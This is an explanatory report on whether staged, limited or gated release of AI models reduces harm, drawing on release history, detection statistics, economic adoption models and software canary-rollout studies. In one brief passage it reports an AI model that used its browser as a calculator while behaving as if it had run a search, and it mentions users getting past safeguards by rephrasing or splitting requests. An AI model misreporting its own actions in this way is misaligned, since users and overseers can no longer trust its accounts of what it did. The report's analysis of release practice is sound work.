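# Does staged or limited release reduce the harm done by AI products?

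## What staged and limited release mean

A staged release introduces a product in planned steps, each of which reaches more people or offers more capability than the last. A limited release gives access only to chosen users, whether or not the firm plans to widen it. Both practices are routine in the software industry. They drew wide attention among AI developers in 2019, when OpenAI released its text-generating model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. In June 2026, OpenAI released its model GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners first because the US government had asked it to. The group had roughly 20 approved customers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

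The safety argument for releasing AI products slowly is that it reduces harm. Testing that claim requires some definitions, because firms use the same name for withholding quite different things.

### What a firm can hold back

The simplest way to limit a release is to limit the number of users. In a gradual rollout, a firm sends a software change to a small share of its users or machines and raises the share if nothing goes wrong. Engineers call the first group the canary and the successively larger groups rings. If problems appear in the canary group, the firm can return everyone to the earlier version, which is called a rollback. A waitlist also limits numbers, though usually for a new product rather than a change to an old one. In both cases it matters little who gets access early, and the firm may even pick people at random.

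A firm can instead limit access to certain kinds of user. The partners in the GPT-5.6 preview got access because of who they were. Through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, OpenAI also verifies the identity of security workers before giving them capabilities it withholds from the public. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) places the programme midway between a small closed circle and a public release. When a firm picks its early users for their good conduct, their behaviour shows little about how everyone else will act.

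Some developers release a product to the whole public but hold back part of its capability, either by publishing a smaller, weaker model first or by switching certain features off. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the example of Google's cloud service for analysing images, whose face recognition works only on certain celebrities.

Finally, a developer can hold back a model's weights, the numbers (also called parameters) that are set in training and determine what the model does. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A developer may offer a model online first and publish the weights later. Stability AI planned to do this with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days after the online version opened (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*).

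Real launches mix these forms. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps AI developers comply with the EU's AI Act, has a single entry for "staging the access", which covers restricting access to vetted users, expanding access gradually based on monitoring, and not offering the weights for download at first. Under Partnership on AI's *Deployment Guidance*, developers with a phased rollout pick the category that fits their current stage and return to the guidance as their plans progress. That seems right, since the risk a model poses changes if it is open to fifty auditors today and downloadable next month.

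### Hosted models and open weights

The most important of these distinctions is between hosted and open-weight models. A hosted model runs on its developer's or a partner's computers, and users reach it through a website or an API, an interface that lets other software send it requests. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.

Shevlane explains the difference between hosting a model and giving out its weights by noting that a trained model is both a tool and a piece of information. Hosting lets people use the tool without giving them the information needed to rebuild or alter it. The developer can then monitor use, shut out people who break the rules, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. A developer who gives out the weights loses these powers and cannot take the file back, and anyone who receives it can pass it on or retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

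Partial disclosure does not solve the problem. Shevlane describes how researchers at Microsoft, worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users either could not run it or found substitute code online and had the complete working model. Restricting downloads to approved people is also unreliable. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) note in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that Meta's Llama model appeared online one week after Meta began offering it to researchers on request.

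A developer can, at least in principle, reverse every step in the staged release of a hosted model, but cannot reverse the release of its weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says open-weight models have "no undo button". Hosting does not make a model safe, but it gives the developer a chance to notice harmful use and respond. Users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller parts, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

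### How the meaning of "staged release" moved

In 2019, OpenAI used "staged release" to mean releasing smaller versions of a model before larger ones. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that staggering the four versions of GPT-2 left time to analyse the risks, and that findings from the smaller models could inform decisions about the larger ones. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) still defines staged release as releasing a smaller model first, then larger ones only if no meaningful cases of misuse appear.

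By then the large companies had mostly stopped publishing the weights of their most powerful language models, a trend that Solaiman traces from GPT-2 onwards. When a company hosts a model instead, it is natural to stage the release by varying who may use it. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) accordingly describes staged release as opening a model to more people in steps, with outside auditors and expert testers getting access before the public. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), list the staged release of weights and the gradual release of access separately. In *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), an interviewee proposes increasing openness in stages, from research papers to an API and then to the weights.

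The drift in meaning makes evidence easy to misapply. Each step of the GPT-2 release made another set of weights permanently public, but OpenAI could have closed the GPT-5.6 preview the next day. Applying good or bad results from one to the other therefore requires an argument that the comparison holds.

### Three ways the practice might reduce harm

Staged or limited release can reduce harm most directly by exposing fewer people to a flaw. If only a thousand people have access to a model that gives dangerous medical advice, at most a thousand can receive that advice before someone notices. This works even if the developer learns nothing in advance, as long as someone spots the flaw before the next stage. Gipiškis and colleagues add that a small hosted release is easy to update or shut down because few people depend on it yet.

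The developer may also learn from early users and fix the product. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company wanted to find out from its June 2026 preview whether its safeguards constrained misuse and whether they got in the way of legitimate work. How much a developer learns depends on who gets early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends independent audits during a staged release, but concedes that the early stage may not reveal every use of a model. It suggests, as one remedy, letting a neutral third party choose who gets early access. This could also reassure auditors who fear that the developer will cut them off for reporting something unflattering.

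Finally, outsiders may gain time to prepare. Solaiman and colleagues hoped that releasing GPT-2 in stages had given other people "time to adapt and react", with researchers working on defences and the public growing warier of what it read. For models that can find security flaws in software, the defenders' head start is the time between the first restricted use of a capability and its wide availability.

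A delay protects people only if someone uses it to prepare; otherwise the same harm arrives later. Bernardi and colleagues describe a causal chain in which a developer creates a capability, the capability spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Staged release acts on the spread, and preparation acts on the later steps. In their example of a criminal who uses a model to write deceptive emails, a company can train its staff to recognise such messages, or restrict sensitive files to a few people so that one successful trick yields less. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) argues that selected defenders who receive a model early get an exclusive head start only if they finish deploying their protection before the public release and before adversaries obtain a comparable model elsewhere.

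### Four kinds of harm

Gipiškis and colleagues define harm broadly, as a negative event or social development that causes damage or loss to people, property or the environment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It helps to divide the systemic risks in two when judging staged release, because the question is always whether a small group of early users could reveal or contain the harm.

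A product malfunctions when it fails to do what it should, such as when a model invents a fact, writes faulty code, or deletes a file while acting for a user. Staged release is most likely to reduce this kind of harm because early users encounter such failures in ordinary use. However, a small group of users may never encounter the rare ones.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers deliberate misuse of AI for fraud, non-consensual intimate imagery, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Vetting keeps out many of the people who would misuse a product in these ways, so an early stage limited to vetted users will include almost no misuse for developers to learn from. The victims of misuse are often not users of the product.

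Some harm builds up with use, and a harm that takes six months to develop will not appear in a two-week preview, however carefully the firm watches. Early evidence in the same survey links reliance on AI tools to weaker critical thinking, and a small share of the tens of millions of people who use AI companion apps show growing loneliness and less social contact.

AI can also harm society at large, for example if jobs disappear across an occupation or the public stops trusting genuine recordings. This kind of harm depends on how many people and companies adopt AI in total, often across many firms' products. It cannot be observed in a test group smaller than society itself, though a slower spread might leave more time to adjust.

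### What would count as evidence

If a firm opens a model to a thousand people, waits a month, opens it to everyone, and nothing bad happens, the stages may have worked. The model may equally have been harmless from the start, or the harm may have occurred where the firm was not looking. When Solaiman and colleagues monitored public forums for misuse of GPT-2, they found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse. They acknowledged that this did not rule it out, since groups with the resources of a state are harder to watch. *Beyond the Binary* makes the same point about open-weight models in general, that the lack of a catastrophe so far does not show they are safe. A preview that turns up twenty serious flaws is just as ambiguous, because the product may be poor or the preview may have worked as intended.

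Every claim about staged release therefore needs a counterfactual, a specific account of what would have happened had the firm released the product differently. The firm might have launched it to everyone on the first day, hosted the model without ever making it downloadable, or released nothing while a competitor offered something similar. Commey argues that the comparison also has to be made person by person, or at least group by group. Withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to a comparable one. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group may steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model, while a volunteer who maintains free software can do none of these. A restriction could therefore delay the volunteer more than the criminals.

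Each of the three ways of reducing harm requires different evidence. To show that limited exposure helped, one needs the number of people who encountered a flaw before it was fixed and an estimate of how many would have encountered it in a full launch. To show that the developer learned something, one needs a flaw that earlier testing missed, that surfaced in an early stage, and that the developer fixed before widening access. To show that the delay helped outsiders prepare, one needs evidence that they did something useful during it that they would not otherwise have done as soon. A company's statement that it released a model gradually and responsibly does not establish any of these.

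Comparing staged launches with unstaged ones does not solve the problem. Firms tend to stage the products that worry them, so staged products could cause more harm than others even if staging helps. Firms also add other precautions at the same time. OpenAI said it was using both stronger safeguards and a phased release for GPT-5.6 Sol because of the jump in the model's capabilities and its own uncertainty about the model. If GPT-5.6 Sol causes little harm, it will be hard to tell whether the safeguards or the phased release was responsible.

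A randomised experiment would remove this bias, because chance would decide who got the product early. Firms do run such experiments on individual software changes. In a controlled rollout, the firm randomly splits each ring into people who get the change and people who do not, and compares them. Firms rarely do this when launching a whole AI product. A company that has announced a product is reluctant to refuse half its customers for months while a rival serves them. People who have access can share it, and Solaiman lists shared passwords and shared screens among the ways around a restriction. The product can also harm people in the group without access, since the target of a fraudulent email need not have an account with the model that wrote it. The worst harms are so rare that the firm would probably record none in either group. Random assignment would also defeat the purpose of a release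 to vetted partners, who are chosen deliberately. Testing whether staging itself works would require randomising launches rather than users, and no firm has enough comparable models to do that.

The evidence is therefore incomplete and comes from several kinds of sources. Experiments and failures in ordinary software show which problems early groups of users catch and what happens when a faulty change reaches everyone at once. The record of AI launches since 2019 is more directly relevant, but it has no comparison group. Expert surveys and economic models of competition add judgement and theory where nobody has measured the outcome.

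## How limiting a launch could reduce harm, and how many users it takes to find a problem

Engineers who run large online services sometimes release a new version to only part of their traffic, which is called a canary release, and estimate the harm from a fault by multiplying its failure rate by the share of traffic exposed. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance on introducing software changes, gives the example of a new version of a web service that fails 20% of the requests it receives. If the new version handles all the traffic, 20% of requests fail, but if it handles 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. The harm is proportional to the share of traffic exposed as long as engineers take equally long to notice and reverse the fault whatever that share is.

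Google concedes that this model has clear flaws but considers it a solid starting point. The model's most important simplification is to assume that engineers always catch the fault in the canary. Without that assumption, the size of the first group matters less than one might expect.

### A formula for expected harm

Suppose a flaw does harm h to each user each day, N people would use the product after a full launch, and the firm would then take T days to notice and repair the flaw. A full launch would do total harm hNT.

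Now suppose the firm first gives the product to a share f of those users for T1 days. These early users suffer harm of h × fN × T1. With probability d, the firm finds the flaw and fixes it before anyone else gets the product, and the harm stops there. With probability 1 − d, the firm misses the flaw, opens the product to everyone and causes the full hNT after all. Dividing the expected harm of the staged launch by that of the full launch gives:

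relative harm = f(T1/T) + (1 − d)

A result of 1 means staging made no difference, and 0.5 means it halved the expected harm. The term f(T1/T) is the harm to the early users, and 1 − d is the chance that the firm misses the flaw at that stage. If the firm is certain to find the flaw (d = 1) and T1 equals T, the relative harm is f, as in Google's example.

If the first group is 1% of users and T1 equals T, a 95% chance of finding the flaw gives a relative harm of 0.01 + 0.05, or 0.06. With only a 20% chance, the relative harm is 0.81, and making the first group ten times smaller lowers it only to 0.801. If admitting ten times as many early users would raise the chance of detection from 20% to 95%, the firm should admit them, because the relative harm would fall from 0.81 to 0.15.

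Staging increases harm whenever d is smaller than f(T1/T). For example, a fault that millions of users would report within a day may go unnoticed for a month in a small group. If that group is 5% of users, its members alone suffer 1.5 times the harm of a full launch.

A delay also gives outsiders time to prepare, and the formula can include this. If their preparations cut the harm from a missed flaw by a share a, the relative harm becomes f(T1/T) + (1 − d)(1 − a). With a 20% chance of detection, preparations that halve the later harm lower the relative harm of the 1% launch from 0.81 to 0.41. Preparation therefore reduces harm most when early users are unlikely to reveal the problem.

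### How many testers it takes to see one case

A firm that relies on cases among its testers can detect a flaw only if the flaw harms at least one of them. If the flaw harms each user with probability p, all n testers escape harm with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one case is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For such a firm, d can be no higher than this, because someone must still notice the case, connect it to the product and repair the flaw.

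The table applies the formula to a harm that affects 1 user in 100,000. The last column gives the highest rate of harm that is still plausible if no cases appear.

| Testers | Chance of at least one case | Upper bound if there are none |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | about 1 in 330 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | about 1 in 3,300 |
| 100,000 | 63% | about 1 in 33,000 |
| 300,000 | 95% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | about 1 in 330,000 |

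The upper bounds come from the "rule of three" in medical statistics. If no cases appear among n people, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. The bound is the rate p at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no cases, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact solution, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3/n for large groups because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

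Drug regulators require companies to use the rule when a suspected side effect has not appeared in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The rule does not account for cases that went unrecorded, so *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply when a company reports no serious incidents in its preview.

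In practice, one case is rarely enough to reveal a problem. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked whether OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had developed any new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. They assumed their automated audit would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 sampled items, they could rule out only misbehaviour more common than about 1 in 35,000 (0.00286%). The rule of three would have given about 1 in 233,000 for the same sample.

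Developers can do some of this searching before any user gets the product. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. They found that this method would have exposed a fault in GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. However, the method underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would show that fault, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the actual figure was 35.2. Like live testing, it also needs a large sample to find rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

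Small tests can also help forecast risks at a larger scale. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked a model the same question repeatedly to estimate how often it gave a harmful answer, even when most answers were harmless. They then used the riskiest questions in a small set to predict how risky the worst questions would be in a much larger set. When they extrapolated from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough to warn a developer that problems may appear after a wider release even if a beta test found few, but not to predict how much harm will follow.

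### Choosing the size of each stage

A larger first group puts more people at risk but is more likely to reveal the flaw. Suppose a product has a million users and a flaw that harms 1 user in 100,000 during each stage, and each stage lasts as long as it would take to fix the flaw after a full launch. Even if the firm recognises every case, a single first stage with 1% of users leaves 91% of the harm expected from launching to everyone at once. The best single stage includes 23% of users and leaves 33% of that harm.

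Using several stages reduces the expected harm further. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a system at Uber that can give a new feature to 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and finally 100% of users, with a day at each stage. Those steps leave about 20% of the expected harm from the same flaw. Common faults show up at the 1% stage, while few people are exposed, and rarer ones show up at the larger stages. The last users wait four days for the feature.

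Zhao and colleagues warn that a stage without an alert may have had too few users to reveal a problem. One of their methods sets the size of the next stage by the loss the firm will accept. If the firm wants to avoid losing the trips of more than 1,000 users, the software calculates from the results so far how many people it can add while keeping the risk of exceeding that limit low. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) extends the idea to a fixed limit on total harm across the whole release, with an algorithm that expands access as fast as the limit allows. Both methods suit harms that a firm can count quickly and is willing to accept in limited amounts, such as lost orders, but they are of little use for harms that no one has thought to measure.

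### Harm that also happens without the product

When an AI agent deletes a tester's files, the firm knows where to look after one report. A tester's emotional crisis is much harder to interpret, because people have such crises whether or not they use AI. The firm can detect a problem from the number of crises only if it knows how many to expect.

Medical researchers face the same difficulty. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes how researchers planned a study of this painkiller. They calculated that if none of 1,250 patients had liver trouble, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 patients to have liver trouble regardless of the drug, so they added a comparison group.

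A firm needs very large test groups to detect a problem when the harm is rare and the product makes it only slightly more common. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Among 10,000 testers, that is about 15 people. If a new model raised the rate by a tenth, to 0.165%, the firm would expect 16 or 17, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

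To detect that rise reliably, a firm would need more than a million people with the new model and as many without it. A common shortcut estimates the size of each group as 16p(1 − p)/δ², where p is the starting rate and δ is the change to detect. It gives 1.07 million, and the full formula gives 1.10 million. Both assume an 80% chance of detecting a real rise and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. A product would need about 110 million weekly users for a 1% group to be large enough. Larger effects can be detected with far smaller groups, about 16,000 people each for a doubling of the rate.

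This is one reason firms that run controlled rollouts often pause when half the users have a change. *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* (2021) describes the stages below 50% as a way to limit risk and the 50% stage as the point for measuring effects, since two equal groups give the most precise comparison. Comparing the same users before and after a change is a poor substitute because, as Google points out, it may compare a working day with a weekend, when people use the service differently.

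Even a very large experiment depends on good measurement. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it identifies these rare conversations can greatly change the reported numbers, and that it must accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. Because the measure is based on what people tell ChatGPT, a rise might mean that the model had left people worse off, or that more people in distress had come to trust it.

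### Where the formula fails

Adding testers does not help reveal a harm that takes longer to develop than the stage lasts, and most participants use the product for less than the full stage. If people join steadily over a four-week preview, the average participant has had the product for only two weeks by the end. Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, describe a method for comparing two groups while some results are still outstanding. It lets analysts check the figures continuously without being misled about what has happened so far. By design, it does not predict later outcomes, and Lindon and Kallus note that the better of two options may depend on how long one waits.

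The arithmetic also assumes that testers resemble later users. Suppose teenagers will be 10% of a product's eventual users but are only 1% of its 100,000 testers. If the test finds no cases of a harm, that limits the overall rate to about 3 in 100,000, but the limit for the 1,000 teenagers is only about 3 in 1,000. Averages can hide harm to a group even when its members take part in the test. *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* gives the example of a change to the bidding system for online advertisements, which further analysis linked to lower spending by campaigns with small target audiences. Because someone had looked at those campaigns separately, the team was able to adjust the system for each campaign and fix the problem in later rounds.

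People who intend to misuse a product do not behave like a random sample. A fraudster who discovers a useful trick during a preview has good reason to save it for the full release, when there will be more victims and the product will be harder to withdraw. Jones and colleagues assume that later attempts at misuse resemble earlier ones, so their forecasts do not cover this case.

Some faults do not occur in a small group. Google notes that performance problems usually appear only under heavy load, so a canary released at a quiet hour may miss them. Social effects can also depend on scale. Gans (2024) points out in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that a new social media algorithm may seem harmless in a short trial but still change how people behave once everyone has it. A canary can also harm the comparison group, for example when both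 groups share a database. This makes the two groups look more alike, so the firm underestimates the damage.

Finally, in the formula, harm builds up daily and stops when the firm repairs the flaw. Google says its version leaves out incidents such as data leaks, which a rollback cannot reverse. A rollback also cannot recall published model weights. If a single case would be a catastrophe, the firm needs evidence from tests in which nobody can get hurt, because waiting for a case to appear among the testers is unacceptable.

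### Economic models of gradual adoption

A formula that counts only harm always gives the best score to a product that nobody uses, so the benefits must be counted too. Economists have modelled how fast a society should adopt a technology that brings large benefits but may be dangerous. Their models cover AI spreading through an economy over years, whereas a firm's preview lasts weeks, but both involve a choice between acting now and learning first.

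The best-known of these models comes from Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Each sector of their economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may or may not lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. If disaster strikes, some of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become. As years pass without a disaster, society becomes more confident that none is coming. A sector should adopt the new technology when:

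αQN − QO > μλη[QO/(ρ − gO) − (α − δ)QN/(ρ − gN)]

The left side is the immediate gain from switching. QO and QN are the quality of the old and new technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss. It is the product of the current belief that a disaster will come (μ), the yearly rate at which it would arrive (λ), the chance of being unable to switch back (η) and the value of what the sector would lose. That value depends on the damage (δ), the growth rates of the two technologies (gO and gN) and the rate at which people discount the future (ρ).

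Adoption therefore starts slowly and then accelerates, with the least dangerous sectors going first. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, society initially puts the chance of a disaster at 20%, and the disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance has fallen to about 8%, and only about 3% of sectors should have adopted the technology. Full adoption takes about 40 years.

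If the new technology improves at 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster progress makes a disaster more damaging, and when future gains are very large, a short delay sacrifices little by comparison. When the potential damage is small relative to what the technology produces, faster progress instead justifies faster adoption.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private firms adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage they might cause. One remedy they propose is to bar it from the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough. Their model gives each sector a single representative firm, so it leaves out the added pressure to adopt quickly when a faster rival could take a firm's customers.

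The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations, and Acemoglu and Lensman say the values behind them are hugely uncertain. The more serious objection is that their model assumes society learns as time passes, however few sectors use the technology. They defend this assumption by arguing that people can often recognise potential misuses without widespread adoption, but they accept that early use might teach society more and so justify experiments in a few sectors.

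Gans, the main critic of the model, builds a two-period alternative in which only use reveals harm, and the chance of discovering it equals the share of people who have adopted AI. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period but has a 35% chance of also causing damage of 3, and people value the second period at 90% of the first. If society could not learn whether AI is harmful, it should not adopt it, because the expected damage of 1.05 exceeds the benefit.

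If society can reverse its decision, however, it should adopt AI fully from the start. The first period has an expected loss of 0.05, but it reveals whether AI is harmful, and there is a 65% chance that society can go on to enjoy the benefit safely. If adoption is irreversible, the best choice in this example is to start at about 46% of full adoption, because a partial launch still provides information and limits how much AI society is stuck with if it proves harmful.

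Which model fits depends on the harm. Gans's assumption that learning rises in proportion to use is too pessimistic for ordinary malfunctions, since a million users will almost certainly encounter a flaw that affects 1 in 100,000, even if those million are a tiny fraction of the eventual total. The assumption is more plausible for effects on schools or public debate, where a preview large enough to reveal the harm may be difficult to reverse. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans argues for more small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited, rather than pausing or rushing ahead everywhere.

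Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a policy that more closely resembles staged release. They show that taxing developers for the harm they cause others does not produce the best outcome, because developers disagree about the risks and a regulator cannot observe what each of them believes. Under their policy, the regulator decides whether a system can go straight to the public or must first undergo a restricted trial, and after the trial decides whether to release or withdraw it. The power to withdraw is essential. If a firm will launch on a fixed date whatever testers find in the preview, and cannot repair a serious flaw by then, the chance of detection and repair in the formula is zero, however many testers it recruits.

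## Controlled experiments on gradual software rollouts

An early release stage limits the harm from a flaw only if someone notices the flaw during that stage. Makers of ordinary software can measure how often they catch flaws early, because they release changes constantly and often test them in controlled rollouts. Random assignment lets them attribute a rise in crashes to the change itself. These rollouts therefore provide the strongest causal evidence on staged release.

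### Four rings at Microsoft

In an ordinary gradual rollout, engineers compare measurements from before and after a release. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) reports that this comparison reliably detects only changes of about 10% or more, partly because other features launch in the same period. A controlled rollout runs both versions at once, so engineers can often detect changes of less than 1%.

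Xia and colleagues recommend four rings, based on their work at Microsoft. They judge each ring partly by guardrail metrics, such as crash rate or loading time, which must not get worse if the rollout is to continue.

| Ring | Size | Usual length | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogfood: developers and staff volunteers | Under 100 to several hundred | Days to a week | People use the feature, and no guardrail metric worsens by more than about 10% |
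| Internal: staff who use the product regularly | Hundreds to thousands | Up to a week | Same 10% limit, and no fall in use of the product |
| Insiders: outside volunteers | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2–4 weeks | The feature has its intended direct effect, and no guardrail metric worsens |
| Production: the general public | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2–4 weeks or longer | Measurable improvement, sometimes weighed against losses elsewhere |

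When a change passes in one ring, everyone in that ring receives it and a new experiment starts in the next. The conditions for passing become stricter with each ring because smaller effects can be detected in larger groups. In the dogfood ring for Office 365, a week of data was enough to detect a 10% change in a typical crash metric. A second week added only about 20% more users and lowered the smallest detectable change to 8%, so waiting longer helped little. Microsoft could detect changes of about 3% in guardrail metrics among the insiders, and it aimed to detect changes of 0.5% or less in the production ring.

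Xia and colleagues examined the logs of hundreds of Office rollouts from 2018. In the two staff rings, 35% of rollouts significantly moved a guardrail metric, mostly by 10% to 50%. Of those, 79% showed the movement within three days and the rest within seven. The team estimated that running for 14 days would have revealed a movement in only another 3% of rollouts.

In the insider and production rings, about 30% of rollouts significantly moved a guardrail metric, typically by less than 10%. Changes normally reach these rings only after passing the staff rings, so testing on staff alone would have missed many of these smaller effects.

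These percentages can include improvements and chance movements, so they are not the chance of detecting a harmful flaw. Xia and colleagues used a strict threshold that gives each metric a 1% chance of a false alarm, but a rollout with ten independent guardrail metrics would still have about a 10% chance of at least one. Calculating the detection rate would also require a count of the harmful changes that passed every ring unnoticed. The team did not put a matching set of changes through ordinary gradual rollouts, so its view that the older method would have been slower rests on experience and on the 10% limit.

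### The feature that testers liked

Early users' enthusiasm can also mislead a firm. In 2017, the Microsoft Word team tried a new default view on Android that enlarged the text and made documents easier to edit. Most insiders who sent comments said they really liked it.

In the experiment, however, engagement rose only among people who created or edited a document during the test, about 30% of users. It fell among the rest, who only opened and read documents. People switched to the other view within five seconds of opening a document 13% more often. Microsoft redesigned the feature so that a document opened in the mobile view only if the user had last closed it in that view.

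One of the team's main success metrics was about 2.5% higher on average with the new view, so a team that checked only the average could have launched it. A before-and-after comparison would have been even less useful, because daily variation was large enough to hide the difference. Randomisation showed that the view had an effect, but the team learned that it served most people worse only by examining readers and editors separately.

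### Checking the results continuously

A standard significance test at the 5% level has a 5% false-alarm rate only if engineers run it once, at a time fixed in advance. If they run it ten times at even intervals as the data accumulate and stop at the first alarm, the rate rises to about 19%. Waiting for the planned date avoids this problem but leaves people exposed to a fault that may have been obvious within minutes.

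*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers at Netflix repeatedly ran tests designed to be run only once. It describes a replacement that engineers can check after every new observation. For each version of the software, the new test estimates a curve showing the share of programmes that start within any given time, with a margin of error around the whole curve. It raises an alarm when the curves for the old and new versions differ by more than their margins allow.

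For a single analysis, the margin is:

ε = √[ln(2/α) / 2n]

For continuous checking, Lindon and colleagues use a wider margin devised by the statisticians Steven Howard and Aaditya Ramdas:

ε = 0.85 √[(ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) / n]

Here n is the number of observations, α is the accepted chance of error and e is about 2.718. With 10,000 observations and a 1% chance of error, the margin is 1.6 percentage points for one analysis and 2.9 for continuous checking. Continuous checking therefore needs about three times as much data for the same precision. In return, engineers can stop as soon as a large fault appears or once they are confident that any difference is too small to matter.

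Netflix compares the full distribution of waiting times because two versions may take equally long to start a programme on average even though one leaves more viewers with very long waits. Those viewers often already have slow connections, and further delay is more likely to make them give up on the service.

In one canary test, the method detected an increase in starting time after about 65 seconds. The median delay had risen by somewhere between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In another, a bug stopped programmes from playing on several devices, and the method detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. Netflix's existing tests would have taken 30 minutes or longer, so reversing the faulty change as soon as the new method raised the alarm would have cut the canary group's exposure by more than 99%. But Lindon and colleagues chose these two cases to demonstrate the method, so the results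 do not indicate how often it is slow or misses a fault.

### Faults that appear later

Some faults, such as memory leaks, do no damage at first. A program with a leak fails to release memory it has finished using, and it works normally until the device runs out. The crash may come within minutes or after hours, depending on the device and how its owner uses it. Many statistical methods for analyzing time until failure assume that a faulty version multiplies the risk of failure by the same factor at all times, which is wrong for a leak because the risk grows as memory fills up.

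Lindon and Kallus applied their 2026 method to a real canary test in which devices joined at different times and had an even chance of getting the new version. At each moment, the method estimates how many devices would have crashed so far if all had received the new version and how many if none had. The increase in crashes was visible almost immediately because some devices failed early.

A simulation by Lindon and Kallus shows how an early decision can go wrong. They created 500 artificial customers and a new version of a product that led people to buy sooner but make fewer and smaller purchases. The new version was ahead at first, but the old one later overtook it.

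### Automatic rollback at Meta and Azure

At a large firm, too many changes go out each day for people to watch them all. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks every code and configuration change entering Meta's live services. For each check, an engineer who runs the service chooses a measurement, such as the share of requests that fail, sets a limit and lists the rollout stages where the check applies. The system then identifies the machines that have received the change and a matching group that has not. Both groups have the same daily traffic peaks, so a gap between them is more informative than a fixed limit.

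If the gap exceeds the limit, most of Meta's rollout systems restore the previous version automatically, and the others pause and call an engineer. A rollback reverses only the change in progress, so it takes little work. Engineers can switch off a check for the smallest canary groups, where random variation would trigger it too often.

False alarms were the main drawback. Each one halted a good change and delayed the changes queued behind it, and engineers who saw too many stopped investigating them. Meta began sorting its alarms into true and false every day, partly by checking whether engineers released the same change again after a rollback. It also let engineers test a revised check on the previous 30 days of data, and it improved the default checks, which most teams never altered. Over one year, the false positive rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 failed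 checks by hand and found that the automatic count of false positives was only slightly too low.

Looser limits would also reduce false alarms, but KL and colleagues warn that a check loose enough never to trigger catches nothing. They give no matching figure for the faults the checks missed. They say the system prevents "a significant number" of serious incidents a year but do not give the number, so outsiders cannot tell how much harm it avoids.

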